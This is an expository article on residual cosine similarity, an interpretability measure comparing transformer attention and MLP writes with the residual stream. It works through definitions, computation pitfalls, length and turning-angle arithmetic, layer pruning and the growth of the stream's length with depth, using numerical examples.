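# Residual cosine similarity: measuring how attention and MLP blocks write to a transformer's residual stream

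## The residual stream and what attention and MLP blocks add to it

Residual cosine similarity is a measure from interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. It applies to transformers, the networks behind today's large language models. A transformer has a long series of blocks, each of which computes a vector (a list of numbers) and adds it to a running total. Residual cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between a block's vector and the running total just before the addition. A value near 1 means the two point in nearly the same direction, a value near −1 means they point in nearly opposite directions, and 0 means they are at right angles. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) computed it throughout Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to get a rough first picture of what each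 layer contributes.

### One token through one layer

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, the token's embedding. In the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the vocabulary holds 50,257 tokens and every vector has 1,600 coordinates. From there on the model keeps one vector per token position and changes it layer by layer. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. (Every position in the text has its own; "the stream" means whichever one is under discussion.)

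Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block, short for multilayer perceptron. Write $h_l$ for the stream as it enters layer $l$. Most current language models are pre-norm transformers, in which the layer computes

$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))$$
$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$
$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$
$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

The model feeds the attention block a copy of $h_l$ normalised to a standard size. The block returns a vector $a_l$, which the model adds to the original $h_l$ to get $\hat{h}_l$. The model then feeds a normalised copy of $\hat{h}_l$ to the MLP and adds the MLP's output, $m_l$, to $\hat{h}_l$. Comparing each block's output with the residual stream just before the addition therefore means comparing $a_l$ with $h_l$, and $m_l$ with $\hat{h}_l$.

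Nothing in these equations overwrites the stream. Layer 0 gives $h_1 = h_0 + a_0 + m_0$, where $h_0$ is the embedding, layer 1 adds $a_1 + m_1$ to that, and after $L$ layers

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l).$$

For the largest GPT-2, with its 48 layers, that is a sum of 97 vectors: one embedding and 96 block outputs.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used this sum as a starting point for analysing transformers. They describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and carries everything one block passes to a later one. Researchers still use their terms. A block "reads" when it multiplies the (normalised) stream by a weight matrix, and it "writes" when the model adds its output back to the stream. The output vector is called a write.

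The sum is exact, so for any given run of the model, one can list which block added what to the stream. But the sum alone does not predict the effect of changing the stream. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, points out that later writes depend on earlier ones. If an experimenter adds a vector $v$ to the stream halfway up the network, the final state will not be the old final state plus $v$, because every later block now reads a different input and returns a different write, and the blocks and the normalisation are both non-linear. The note also argues, plausibly, that the formula alone cannot be what makes a network interpretable, since a network without any running total fits the same formula, with a weight of 1 on the latest block and 0 on all the others.

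### What attention and MLP blocks compute

In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between positions. Scardapane's textbook *Alice's Adventures in a differentiable wonderland* (2024) uses the example "The cat, who belongs to my mother, is on the table". The attention block computes a query vector from the stream at "table", and a key vector and a value vector from the stream at each position. The scaled dot product of the query with each key gives a score for that key's position, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The block then averages the values with these weights and multiplies the average by another matrix. If the key at "cat" matches the query at "table" well, most of what the block writes at "table" comes from "cat", however many words are in between. Models that generate text must not use information from later positions,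 so they set the scores of those positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula. A real attention block runs many of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, and $a_l$ is the sum of what the heads write.

An MLP block applies the same function to each position separately, so it can compute new information from what is already at a position but cannot bring in information from other positions. It multiplies its input by a matrix $W_1$ that expands it, often to four times the width of the stream, then applies a non-linear function $\phi$ to each entry (the classic choice sets negative entries to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix $W_2$ that brings it back to the stream's width. Without constant terms, $\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x)$. Each entry of the expanded vector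 is a neuron, with a row of $W_1$ as its input direction and a column of $W_2$ as its output direction. Roughly, the better the block's input lines up with a neuron's input direction, the more of its output direction the neuron adds to $m_l$.

### Why a block's input has a fixed scale and the stream does not

The $\text{Norm}$ in the update equations is usually one of two functions. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper replacement, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

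$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\odot$ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The model learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ during training and then uses the same values for every input.

RMSNorm first divides the stream by its root mean square. For example, the two-coordinate stream (3, 4) has a root mean square of $\sqrt{12.5}$, about 3.54, and dividing by that gives roughly (0.85, 1.13). The stream (30, 40) gives the same result. Before the multiplication by $\gamma$, every normalized vector has length $\sqrt{d}$, so the block's input depends on the stream's direction but not its length. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026)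 makes the same point about pre-norm models generally, that the next block's computation depends far more on the stream's direction than on its scale.

In a pre-norm transformer, the stream itself is not normalised, so its length can grow with depth. The original 2017 transformer used a different design, now known as post-norm, which normalises the sum $h_l + a_l$ and passes on the result, so the stream returns to a standard size after every block. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, compared the two designs and found that pre-norm models could train without the slow learning-rate warm-up that post-norm models needed. Pre-norm has since become the common choice. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that the same write can turn a short stream a good deal and barely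 move a long one. The block cannot adjust for this token by token, because normalisation has removed the length from its input. Peri-LN, a newer variant, normalises each block's output as well as its input, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) reports that this keeps the size of the stream more regular.

After the last layer, a pre-norm model normalises the stream once more and hands it to the output layer. The output layer holds one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the normalised stream with a token's direction is that token's logit, a raw score, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Since the stream is a sum, each logit splits into a contribution from the embedding and one from every write, a decomposition that *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses to trace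 predictions back to particular blocks. (The final normalisation complicates this a little, but it divides all the contributions by the same number.)

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* in 2020, applies the model's output layer to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to show what the model would predict if no later block wrote anything. In GPT-2, these predictions often start as nonsense or crude guesses and settle close to the final prediction well before the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the method unreliable on BLOOM and GPT-Neo and proposed adding a learned correction before decoding.

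### Features, angles and superposition

Single coordinates of the stream are hard to interpret, so many researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the stream that represents one property of the input, such as the text being in French. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes a state as a weighted sum $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. In the best-known example, from word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". The idea that networks store information this way is a hypothesis with a fair amount of evidence behind it, though the paper warns that it is not a trivial claim.

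Comparing directions means comparing angles, and the cosine of an angle is easy to compute from coordinates:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{|x|\,|y|}.$$

The dot product $x \cdot y$ multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the products, and $|x|$ is the length of $x$. Suppose a stream has two coordinates, the horizontal one for "French" and the vertical one for "plural", and the current state is (4, 3), which has length 5. Its cosine with (8, 6) is 50/(5 × 10) = 1, because (8, 6) points in the same direction and is twice as long. Its cosine with (0.8, 0.6) is also 1, because the formula divides by both lengths. With (−3, 4), the products cancel and the cosine is 0. With (0, −2), a vector that lowers "plural" and leaves "French" unchanged, the cosine is −6/(5 × 2) = −0.6.

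In this example the two features are at right angles, so one can change without affecting the other. A stream with $d$ coordinates has room for only $d$ directions that are all at right angles to each other, and that may not be enough. Elhage and colleagues (2021) calculated that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the preceding MLP blocks contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of them have to write into it.

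Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The toy-models paper demonstrated it with a tiny network that had to compress five features into two coordinates and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only rarely, the network represented extra features at angles other than 90 degrees. Five directions spread evenly round a circle are 72 degrees apart, and each has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. This overlap causes interference, in which a state that contains only one feature looks as if it also contained a little of the neighbouring ones. But rare features are seldom active together, and a non-linear step can filter out small amounts of this noise.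 High-dimensional spaces also have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane does. It is harder to say how far large language models rely on superposition, and Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones.

When the residual stream is crowded, a model may benefit from removing information as well as adding it. Blocks can only add to the stream, so a later block can remove a vector only by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues reported hints of this in 2021. Some MLP neurons had output directions nearly opposite to their input directions, and some attention heads attended mostly to their own position and seemed to write the negative of what they read there. The researchers called this a kind of memory management and added that such components might delete information only under certain conditions.

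Adding $a_l$ to $h_l$ can reinforce what is in the stream, remove some of it, or add something else. We can't tell from the update equations which of these a trained block does, so Csordás and colleagues use cosine measurements to investigate.

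## How residual cosine similarity is defined and computed

Csordás and colleagues take three cosines in every layer, one for each block and one for the layer as a whole:

$$\underbrace{\cos(a_l,\; h_l)}_{\text{attention}} \qquad \underbrace{\cos(m_l,\; h_l + a_l)}_{\text{MLP}} \qquad \underbrace{\cos(a_l + m_l,\; h_l)}_{\text{layer}}$$

In each case, the first vector is a write and the second is its incoming state, the residual stream immediately before the model adds that write. The MLP's incoming state, $h_l + a_l$, is $\hat{h}_l$ in the update equations. The layer's write is the sum of the attention and MLP writes, $a_l + m_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$.

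All three similarities use the same formula, $c = u \cdot h / (|u|\,|h|)$, where $u$ is the write and $h$ is its incoming state. Since $c$ does not depend on the lengths of $u$ and $h$, Csordás and colleagues also measured the relative write size, $r = |u|/|h|$, for the same three pairs.

Their paper has no short name for the measure. The name "residual cosine similarity" seems to come from *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025), a December workshop paper that applied the same three formulas to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which is mostly about a reinforcement-learning method, uses the name in an appendix and credits Hu and colleagues. It gives only the two block formulas and numbers the states differently. The state that enters layer $l$ is $H^{l-1}$ there and $h_l$ in the other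 two papers. The quantities are the same, but anyone who combines a formula from one convention with the numbering from the other will compare a write with the wrong state.

The measurement was in use before it was called residual cosine similarity. *Deja Vu* (2023), a paper on making language models run faster, plotted the cosine between a block's incoming state and its output for Meta's OPT models.

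### From a prompt to one number per block

The computation needs one ordinary run of the model per prompt and no training. Csordás and colleagues used 10 random examples from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, for most of their experiments. While the model processes a prompt, the researcher saves $h_l$, $a_l$ and $m_l$ at every layer, usually with hooks, which are small functions attached to parts of the network. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, each saved quantity is a table with $T$ rows, one per token.

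The cosines are then computed row by row, so the attention write at token 17 is compared only with the stream at token 17. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, each with three cosines (attention, MLP and the whole layer), for a total of 240 per token. Each is averaged over tokens and prompts, and the resulting 240 averages are usually plotted against depth, with the three types shown separately.

Subtracting each state from the next gives the write between them, so the writes themselves don't have to be saved. For the layer's value, the states between layers are enough, and many software libraries return those on request. However, in Hugging Face's Transformers library, the last state in the returned list has usually already gone through the final normalisation, so subtracting the state before it does not give the last layer's write. Rounding can also erase small writes. Many models run in bfloat16,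 a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values near 100 are 0.5 apart. If a coordinate of the stream is 100 and a block adds 0.2, the stored sum is still 100 and the subtraction gives zero. Saving the block's output directly avoids this.

When prompts differ in length, the mean cosine at a block can depend on whether each token or each prompt gets equal weight. Both methods are valid, but when the mean is near zero, the choice can change its sign. Suppose a prompt of 20 tokens has a mean cosine of 0.2 at some block, and a prompt of 180 tokens has a mean of −0.1. Pooling all 200 tokens gives −0.07, while averaging within each prompt first and then over the two prompts gives +0.05.

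### Why the layer's value is not the mean of the block values

It is tempting to think of the layer's cosine as a summary of the other two. Expanding the dot product shows what it really is:

$$\cos(a_l + m_l,\, h_l) = \frac{|a_l|\cos(a_l, h_l) + |m_l|\cos(m_l, h_l)}{|a_l + m_l|}.$$

The longer write gets more weight. The denominator is the length of the combined write, which can be much smaller than $|a_l| + |m_l|$ if the two writes partly cancel. The MLP cosine on the right-hand side is measured against $h_l$, whereas the MLP's own residual cosine similarity is measured against $h_l + a_l$.

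In a two-dimensional example, the stream is $h_l = (10, 0)$, attention writes (1, 3) and the MLP writes (1, −3). The attention value is 0.32. The MLP's incoming state is (11, 3), so the MLP value is 0.06. The combined write is (2, 0), which points exactly along $h_l$, so the layer's value is 1. Each block's write is mostly perpendicular to $h_l$, but the perpendicular components cancel when the two writes are added.

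The layer's value can also have the opposite sign from both block values. With $h_l = (1, 0)$, an attention write of (0.1, 2) and an MLP write of (−0.5, 1), the block values are 0.05 and 0.57, while the layer's value is −0.13. This requires an attention write that is large compared with the stream, because it has to change the stream's direction substantially before the MLP's value is computed.

Hu and colleagues average the layer, attention and MLP values, and place a model's effective depth at the point where this average turns from negative to positive. Effective depth is an estimate of how many layers do more than refine the current prediction. The rule is workable for locating a crossing, but the average itself is harder to interpret because each block's write counts twice, once on its own and once as part of the layer's value. In the first example above, the average is 0.46, which doesn't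 describe either block or the layer.

### Incoming state or resulting state

Hu and colleagues' formulas use the incoming state, as Csordás and colleagues do, but their text describes the measure as comparing a contribution with "the resulting residual state". A reader who implements that description will get different numbers, because the resulting state $h + u$ already contains the write.

How different follows from $c$ and $r$ alone. The dot product of the write with the resulting state is

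$$u \cdot (h + u) = u \cdot h + |u|^2 = |h|^2\,(rc + r^2),$$

and the resulting state's length is

$$|h + u| = |h|\sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}.$$

Dividing the first by the second and by $|u| = r|h|$ gives

$$\cos(u,\, h + u) = \frac{c + r}{\sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}}.$$

If a write is $r = 0.3$ times as long as the incoming state $h$ and has a cosine of $c = -0.2$ with it, the write shortens the stream's component along $h$. Yet its cosine with the resulting state is about +0.10. The sign flips like this whenever $c$ lies between $-r$ and 0. A write of the same length at right angles to the incoming state ($c = 0$) has a cosine of 0.29 with the resulting state.

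| Relative write size $r$ | $c = -0.2$ | $c = 0$ | $c = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

*Cosine of a write with the resulting state, for three values of its cosine with the incoming state.*

For short writes, the shift is close to $r(1 - c^2)$, which is roughly the relative write size $r$. Because $r$ varies, a curve computed with the resulting state would rise and fall with the size of the writes even if their angles to the incoming state never changed.

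There is a third cosine in the literature, between the state before an addition and the state after it:

$$\cos(h,\, h + u) = \frac{1 + rc}{\sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}}.$$

The cosine between the residual stream before and after a write is close to 1 for almost any short write. When the write is 0.3 times as long as the incoming state ($r = 0.3$), this cosine is 0.954 if the cosine between the write and the incoming state is $c = -0.2$, and 0.964 if $c = 0.2$. It therefore barely separates a write that opposes the stream from one that reinforces it. *Deja Vu* reports values near 1 for the before-and-after cosine and near 0 for $c$, and attributes both to the incoming state being much longer than the write. The difference in length explains the values near 1 but not the values near 0, because $c$ depends only on the angle between the write and the incoming state, and a short write can have any angle.

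Csordás and colleagues also plotted the cosine between the states entering neighbouring layers, which was very high, often close to 1. They attributed this to anisotropy, the tendency of a transformer's states to point in similar directions. Anisotropy may well be present, but it isn't required for a high cosine. Each state contains the previous one, so the two will be similar if the layer's write is short. This arithmetic supports their finding that comparing writes with the stream is more informative.

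### Other layouts

The three formulas assume a pre-norm model that runs attention before the MLP. Other designs need small changes, depending on which vector the model adds and what it adds it to.

Pythia, a family of research models from the non-profit EleutherAI, runs the two blocks in parallel:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l)) + \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}'(h_l)).$$

In a parallel model such as Pythia, both blocks read $h_l$ and the model adds both writes to it, so the MLP's value is $\cos(m_l, h_l)$. The earlier expansion of the layer's cosine then contains exactly the two block values, and if both are positive, the layer's value is too. In a sequential model such as Llama, the MLP's dot product is $m_l \cdot h_l + m_l \cdot a_l$, where the second term reflects any tendency of the MLP to reinforce or cancel what attention has just written. The parallel model's dot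 product lacks this term, so MLP curves from Pythia and Llama show slightly different quantities.

Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use the Peri-LN arrangement, which normalises each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. The write is therefore the normalised output. Its cosine with the incoming state can differ from the raw output's because the learned factors $\gamma$ can change the vector's direction as well as its length. If a block returns (3, 4) and $\gamma$ is (2, 0.5), the write points along (6, 2). Against an incoming state of (1, 0), the raw output has a cosine of 0.6 and the write has a cosine of 0.95. A hook on the attention module itself would save the raw output instead of the write.

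In the original post-norm transformer, $\cos(a_l, h_l)$ is still easy to compute, but subtracting successive states no longer recovers the block's output, because the model normalises the sum of that output and the residual stream.

In LayerNorm models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, the blocks cannot read the residual stream's component along the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1), because LayerNorm removes it by subtracting the mean. The final LayerNorm also keeps it from reaching the output layer. This component still counts in $c$, however, and can dominate its value. For example, an incoming state of (6, 4, 6, 4) and a write of (0.5, 1.5, 0.5, 1.5) have a cosine of 0.79. Subtracting their means, 5 and 1, leaves (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), whose cosine is −1, so the write directly opposes the stream in everything that later blocks can read.

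Subtracting each vector's mean from its coordinates before taking the cosine removes the means' effect on $c$, which becomes the Pearson correlation between the two vectors' coordinates. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, can subtract the means from a model's weights when loading it. This leaves the predictions unchanged but changes the raw cosines, so two people can correctly compute different values for the same model.

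RMSNorm has no unreadable direction of this kind. Normalising $h$ doesn't change the cosine until $\gamma$ is applied. The published formulas use $h$ itself, so $c$ compares a write with the residual stream, not with the reweighted version that the block reads.

A more radical change removes the fixed running sum. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes models that form a new weighted mixture of the embedding and earlier writes before each block, using a learned form of attention over depth to set the weights. The block reads that mixture, and its output is included in later mixtures. Such a model has no single state "immediately before the addition", so one could compare a write with either the mixture its block has just read or the plain sum of everything written so far. These can point in different directions, and the definition does not specify which to use.

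### Averaging cosines and averaging vectors

Csordás and colleagues report an "average cosine similarity", which is most naturally read as the mean of the per-token cosines. Averaging the vectors first and then taking one cosine can give the opposite answer.

Suppose two tokens have incoming states (3, 4) and (3, −4), and a block writes (1, −2) at the first and (1, 2) at the second. Each write has a cosine of −0.45 with its own incoming state, so the mean cosine is −0.45. But the average state is (3, 0) and the average write is (1, 0), which have a cosine of +1. At both tokens, the block mostly reduces the second coordinate, which differs between the tokens, and adds a little to the first, which they share. Averaging the vectors cancels the second coordinate and leaves only the first. The per-token calculation is therefore the right one for measuring what a block does to its incoming state.

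There is also an intermediate version, which someone could reach by following the notation too literally. In the paper's equations, $h_l$ and $a_l$ stand for whole tables of $T$ rows. Treating each table as one long vector gives

$$\frac{\sum_t u_t \cdot h_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t |u_t|^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t |h_t|^2}},$$

where $t$ runs over token positions. This keeps every write paired with its own state, but tokens with long vectors dominate the result. Let one token have a state of length 100, a write of length 10 and a cosine of 0.5, and let another have a state of length 10, a write of length 1 and a cosine of −0.5. The mean of the two cosines is 0. The pooled formula gives 0.49, almost as if the second token did not exist. In trained models a few tokens can have states far longer than the rest, so this is more than a curiosity.

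Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, warn that averages over layers, tokens or inputs can obscure differences between tokens within the same layer. For example, a block with a cosine of 0.3 at half the tokens and −0.3 at the other half has a mean cosine of 0, and so does a block that writes at right angles to the stream at every token. A histogram of the per-token values, which are already computed for the mean, distinguishes the two cases.

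## What the cosine says about length and direction

At a single token, the cosine $c$ and the relative write size $r$ together determine how much a write changes the residual stream's length and direction. Neither number is enough on its own. For example, a write with a negative cosine can still lengthen the stream if $r$ is large enough.

### Splitting a write in two

Any write $u$ is the sum of a parallel part, which lies along the incoming state $h$, and an orthogonal part $u_\perp$ at right angles to it:

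$$u = rc\,h + u_\perp, \qquad |u_\perp| = r\sqrt{1-c^2}\,|h|.$$

The factor $rc$ comes from projecting the write onto the stream: $u \cdot h / |h|^2 = |u||h|c/|h|^2 = rc$. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the length of what remains. He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, call this factor $\alpha$ and write the new state as

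$$h + u = (1 + rc)\,h + u_\perp.$$

The parallel part rescales what was already in the stream, and the orthogonal part adds a component in some other direction. *Revisiting Residual Connections* (Cho et al., 2025) uses the same split for image-recognition networks.

If a write is 0.3 times as long as the incoming state $h$ and has a cosine of −0.2 with it, the part of the write parallel to $h$ is $-0.06\,h$ and the orthogonal part has length $0.294\,|h|$. Changing the cosine to +0.2 makes the parallel part $+0.06\,h$ and leaves the length of the orthogonal part the same.

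The parallel part's share of the write's squared length is $(rc)^2/r^2 = c^2$. At a cosine of 0.2 or −0.2, the parallel part accounts for 4 percent of the squared length and the orthogonal part for 96 percent. The two parts have equal length when $c$ is about 0.71 or −0.71. He and colleagues report the ratio of the two lengths, $|c|/\sqrt{1-c^2}$. This ratio is about 0.2 at both 0.2 and −0.2, so it does not distinguish a write that points along the stream from one that points against it.

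The cosine also doesn't determine the direction of the orthogonal part. The stream in Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 coordinates, so the orthogonal part can lie anywhere in a space of 8,191 dimensions. Two writes that each have a cosine of 0.2 with the same state have a cosine of −0.92 with each other if their orthogonal parts point in opposite directions.

### The new length and the turning angle

The new state has a component of length $(1+rc)|h|$ along the old one and a component of length $r\sqrt{1-c^2}\,|h|$ at right angles to it. Its length is the one already derived for the resulting state, and the ratio of the two components gives the angle $\varphi$ between the old state and the new one:

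$$|h+u| = |h|\sqrt{1+2rc+r^2}, \qquad \tan\varphi = \frac{r\sqrt{1-c^2}}{1+rc}.$$

If $1+rc$ is negative, the write more than cancels the old state, and the stream turns by more than 90 degrees. With $r = 0.3$ and $c = -0.2$, the stream ends up at 0.985 times its old length and turns by 17.4 degrees. With the same $r$ and $c = +0.2$, it ends up at 1.1 times its old length and turns by 15.5 degrees.

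| Cosine $c$ | Parallel part | Length of orthogonal part | New length | Turning angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | −0.27 | 0.13 | 0.742 | 10.2° |
| −0.5 | −0.15 | 0.26 | 0.889 | 17.0° |
| −0.2 | −0.06 | 0.29 | 0.985 | 17.4° |
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.044 | 16.7° |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 1.100 | 15.5° |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 1.179 | 12.7° |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 1.277 | 5.9° |

*Effect of a write with relative size $r = 0.3$. Lengths are multiples of the incoming state's length.*

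A write at right angles still lengthens the stream, by 4.4 percent in this case. To shorten the stream, the parallel part has to take away more than the orthogonal part adds, which means $2rc + r^2 < 0$, or

$$c < -\frac{r}{2}.$$

For $r = 0.3$, a write lengthens the stream if its cosine is above the threshold of −0.15. A write of that size with a cosine of −0.1 points partly against the stream but still makes it 1.5 percent longer. When writes are very short, the threshold is close to zero, so the sign of $c$ almost determines whether the stream gets longer or shorter. A write more than twice as long as the stream lengthens it regardless of direction.

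The cosine also limits how much a write can shorten the stream. For a given negative $c$, the stream shortens most at $r = -c$, where the write cancels the stream's component along the write's direction and leaves a state of length $\sqrt{1-c^2}\,|h|$. At $c = -0.2$ that is $0.98\,|h|$, a reduction of 2 percent. So a mildly negative average cosine does not describe a block that removes much of the stream's length, however long its writes are.

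The turning angle depends mostly on $r$ when the cosine is moderate. In the table, it changes by less than two degrees between $c = -0.5$ and $c = 0.2$. For $r$ below 1, the largest possible angle is $\arcsin r$, which occurs when $c = -r$. A negative cosine gives a slightly larger turn than a positive one of the same size because it shortens the component along the old direction, making the orthogonal component larger relative to it.

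### What a change of length does later on

If a write is purely parallel, with $c = 1$ and $r = 0.3$, the stream becomes $1.3h$. The next block normalises its input, so its output is the same as it would be without the parallel write. If that output has length $0.3\,|h|$ and is at right angles to the stream, it turns the stream by 13.0 degrees instead of 16.7. The parallel write therefore gives everything already in the stream 1.3 times as much weight relative to all later writes.

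The parallel parts in the running example are much smaller, but the stream's total length still affects how far a later write turns it. A later orthogonal write of length $0.3\,|h|$ turns the stream by 16.9 degrees after the write with $c = -0.2$, and by 15.3 degrees after the write with $c = +0.2$.

A purely parallel write by the last block would leave the model's predictions unchanged, provided it did not reverse the stream, because there are no later writes for the extra length to outweigh and the final normalisation would divide it out. During training, however, length also affects the gradients, the signals sent backwards through the network to adjust its weights. McClendon and colleagues say that a large stream makes almost no difference in the forward pass but has important effects on these gradients.

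### The cosine between a layer's input and its output

The cosine of the turning angle, $\cos\varphi$, is the before-and-after cosine $\cos(h,\, h+u)$. It has a much longer record of practical use than $c$, mainly in pruning, which removes parts of a trained network to reduce the computation it needs. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) define a layer's Block Influence as 1 minus the mean cosine between the states entering and leaving it, using "block" to mean a whole layer. They ran models on sample text, scored every layer and deleted those with the lowest scores. After they deleted 27 percent of Llama 2 7B, the model kept 86 percent of its average benchmark score, but its score on XSum, a summarisation test, fell from 19.4 to 0.67.

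Block Influence and $c$ are easy to confuse, since both are averages of cosines that involve the stream. For short writes,

$$1 - \cos\varphi \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,r^2(1-c^2).$$

Block Influence is therefore about half the squared length of the orthogonal part, relative to the stream. In this approximation, the sign of $c$ makes no difference. Men and colleagues also tried ranking layers by the length of the write relative to the new state, and found that this did nearly as well. The formula suggests that this is because both scores depend mostly on $r$ unless $c$ is far from zero. The scores differ when a write is long and parallel to the stream. A layer that doubled the stream would have a Block Influence of zero, so it would be removed first, but if later writes kept the same length, deleting it would double their size relative to the stream.

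An input-output cosine close to 1 can also occur when a layer writes a fair amount to the stream. *Deja Vu* ran Meta's OPT models on web text and found that in OPT-175B, the states at consecutive layers had a cosine of about 0.99 from the second layer on. That is a turn of 8 degrees, which requires an orthogonal write 14 percent as long as the stream. If each of 96 layers turned the stream that far, with every write orthogonal to the first state and to all earlier writes, the last state would have a cosine of only 0.38 with the first.

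The input-output cosines near 1 that *Deja Vu* reports around individual blocks follow from the stream's greater length. When $r$, the write's length divided by the stream's, is below 1, the input-output cosine $\cos\varphi$ is at least $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. A write 5 percent as long as the stream therefore gives an input-output cosine of at least 0.9987, whatever the write-stream cosine $c$. The stream's greater length does not explain the write-stream cosines near 0 in OPT.

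How far a layer turns the stream is an unreliable guide to how much the model needs that layer. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, removed the middle layers of three models one at a time and tested each reduced model on ten datasets. The correlation between a layer's cosine score and the change in accuracy had a magnitude of 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. Layer 16 of OLMo scored as nearly irrelevant, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66 percent. The paper also reports that the cosine ranking misplaced layers in 93.8 percent of cases. This is weaker evidence against the ranking than it seems, because a miss by one place counts as an error and a random ordering of 28 layers would misplace about 96 percent of them.

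Hinostroza and colleagues also prove that a stricter cutoff cannot fix the problem. For any score, however small, there is a transformer with perfect accuracy whose lowest-scoring layer has exactly that score, and removing that layer drops the accuracy to zero. In their construction, later layers amplify a tiny change. The same warning applies to $r$ and $c$, since neither measures what later blocks do with a write. *Output-Aware Block Influence* (2026) tries to correct for this by first mapping each layer's write to the end of the network, using the average first-order effect of small changes at that layer on the final state.

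### How the stream's length grows with depth

For a fixed write, $r$ depends on the current length of the stream, which grows considerably in most pre-norm models. Figliolia and Millidge work out a simple reference case in which the state starts at length 1 and each write has length 1 and is at right angles to the current state. After $n$ writes, the length is $\sqrt{1+n}$. The first write turns the stream by 45 degrees and the 96th by less than 6. If the writes were all parallel to the state instead, the length would be $1+n$.

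Men and colleagues give a similar argument for networks at random initialisation, where the stream's length grows roughly with the square root of depth while the size of the writes stays about the same. Deeper writes are therefore smaller relative to the stream, and the input-output cosine approaches 1. In trained models, they found that the last layer is an exception. Removing it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 7.6 to 13.4, and nearly all the increase came from losing the MLP. They suggest this MLP effectively works as part of the output layer.

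In trained models, the residual stream can lengthen much faster than the square-root rule predicts. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the stream in GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, lengthened by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to nearly a factor of five over those 36 layers. Most of the other models they tested also had long stretches of exponential growth.

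The length formula gives $2rc + r^2 = 0.092$ for the layer's combined write when the stream grows by 4.5 percent. With $c = 0$, the write would have to be 30 percent as long as the stream. At 10 percent, it would need a cosine of 0.41, and at 4.5 percent it would have to be exactly parallel. Heimersheim and Turner found that the actual writes were much too short to produce this growth if they were perpendicular to the stream, but would have produced too much growth if they were parallel to it. They did not measure the cosines, but the lengths imply that writes in these layers of GPT2-XL pointed, on balance, somewhat along the stream.

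The writes also had to grow with the stream, even though every block receives an input of fixed size. Heimersheim and Turner looked for the cause in the weights and found that the matrices that determine what attention writes grew with depth at about the same rate as the writes. They also fed normalised random vectors to the MLPs, whose outputs grew at the expected rate in layers 30 to 43. This is decent evidence that the growth is built into the later blocks, though the random vectors produced far larger outputs than real text did.

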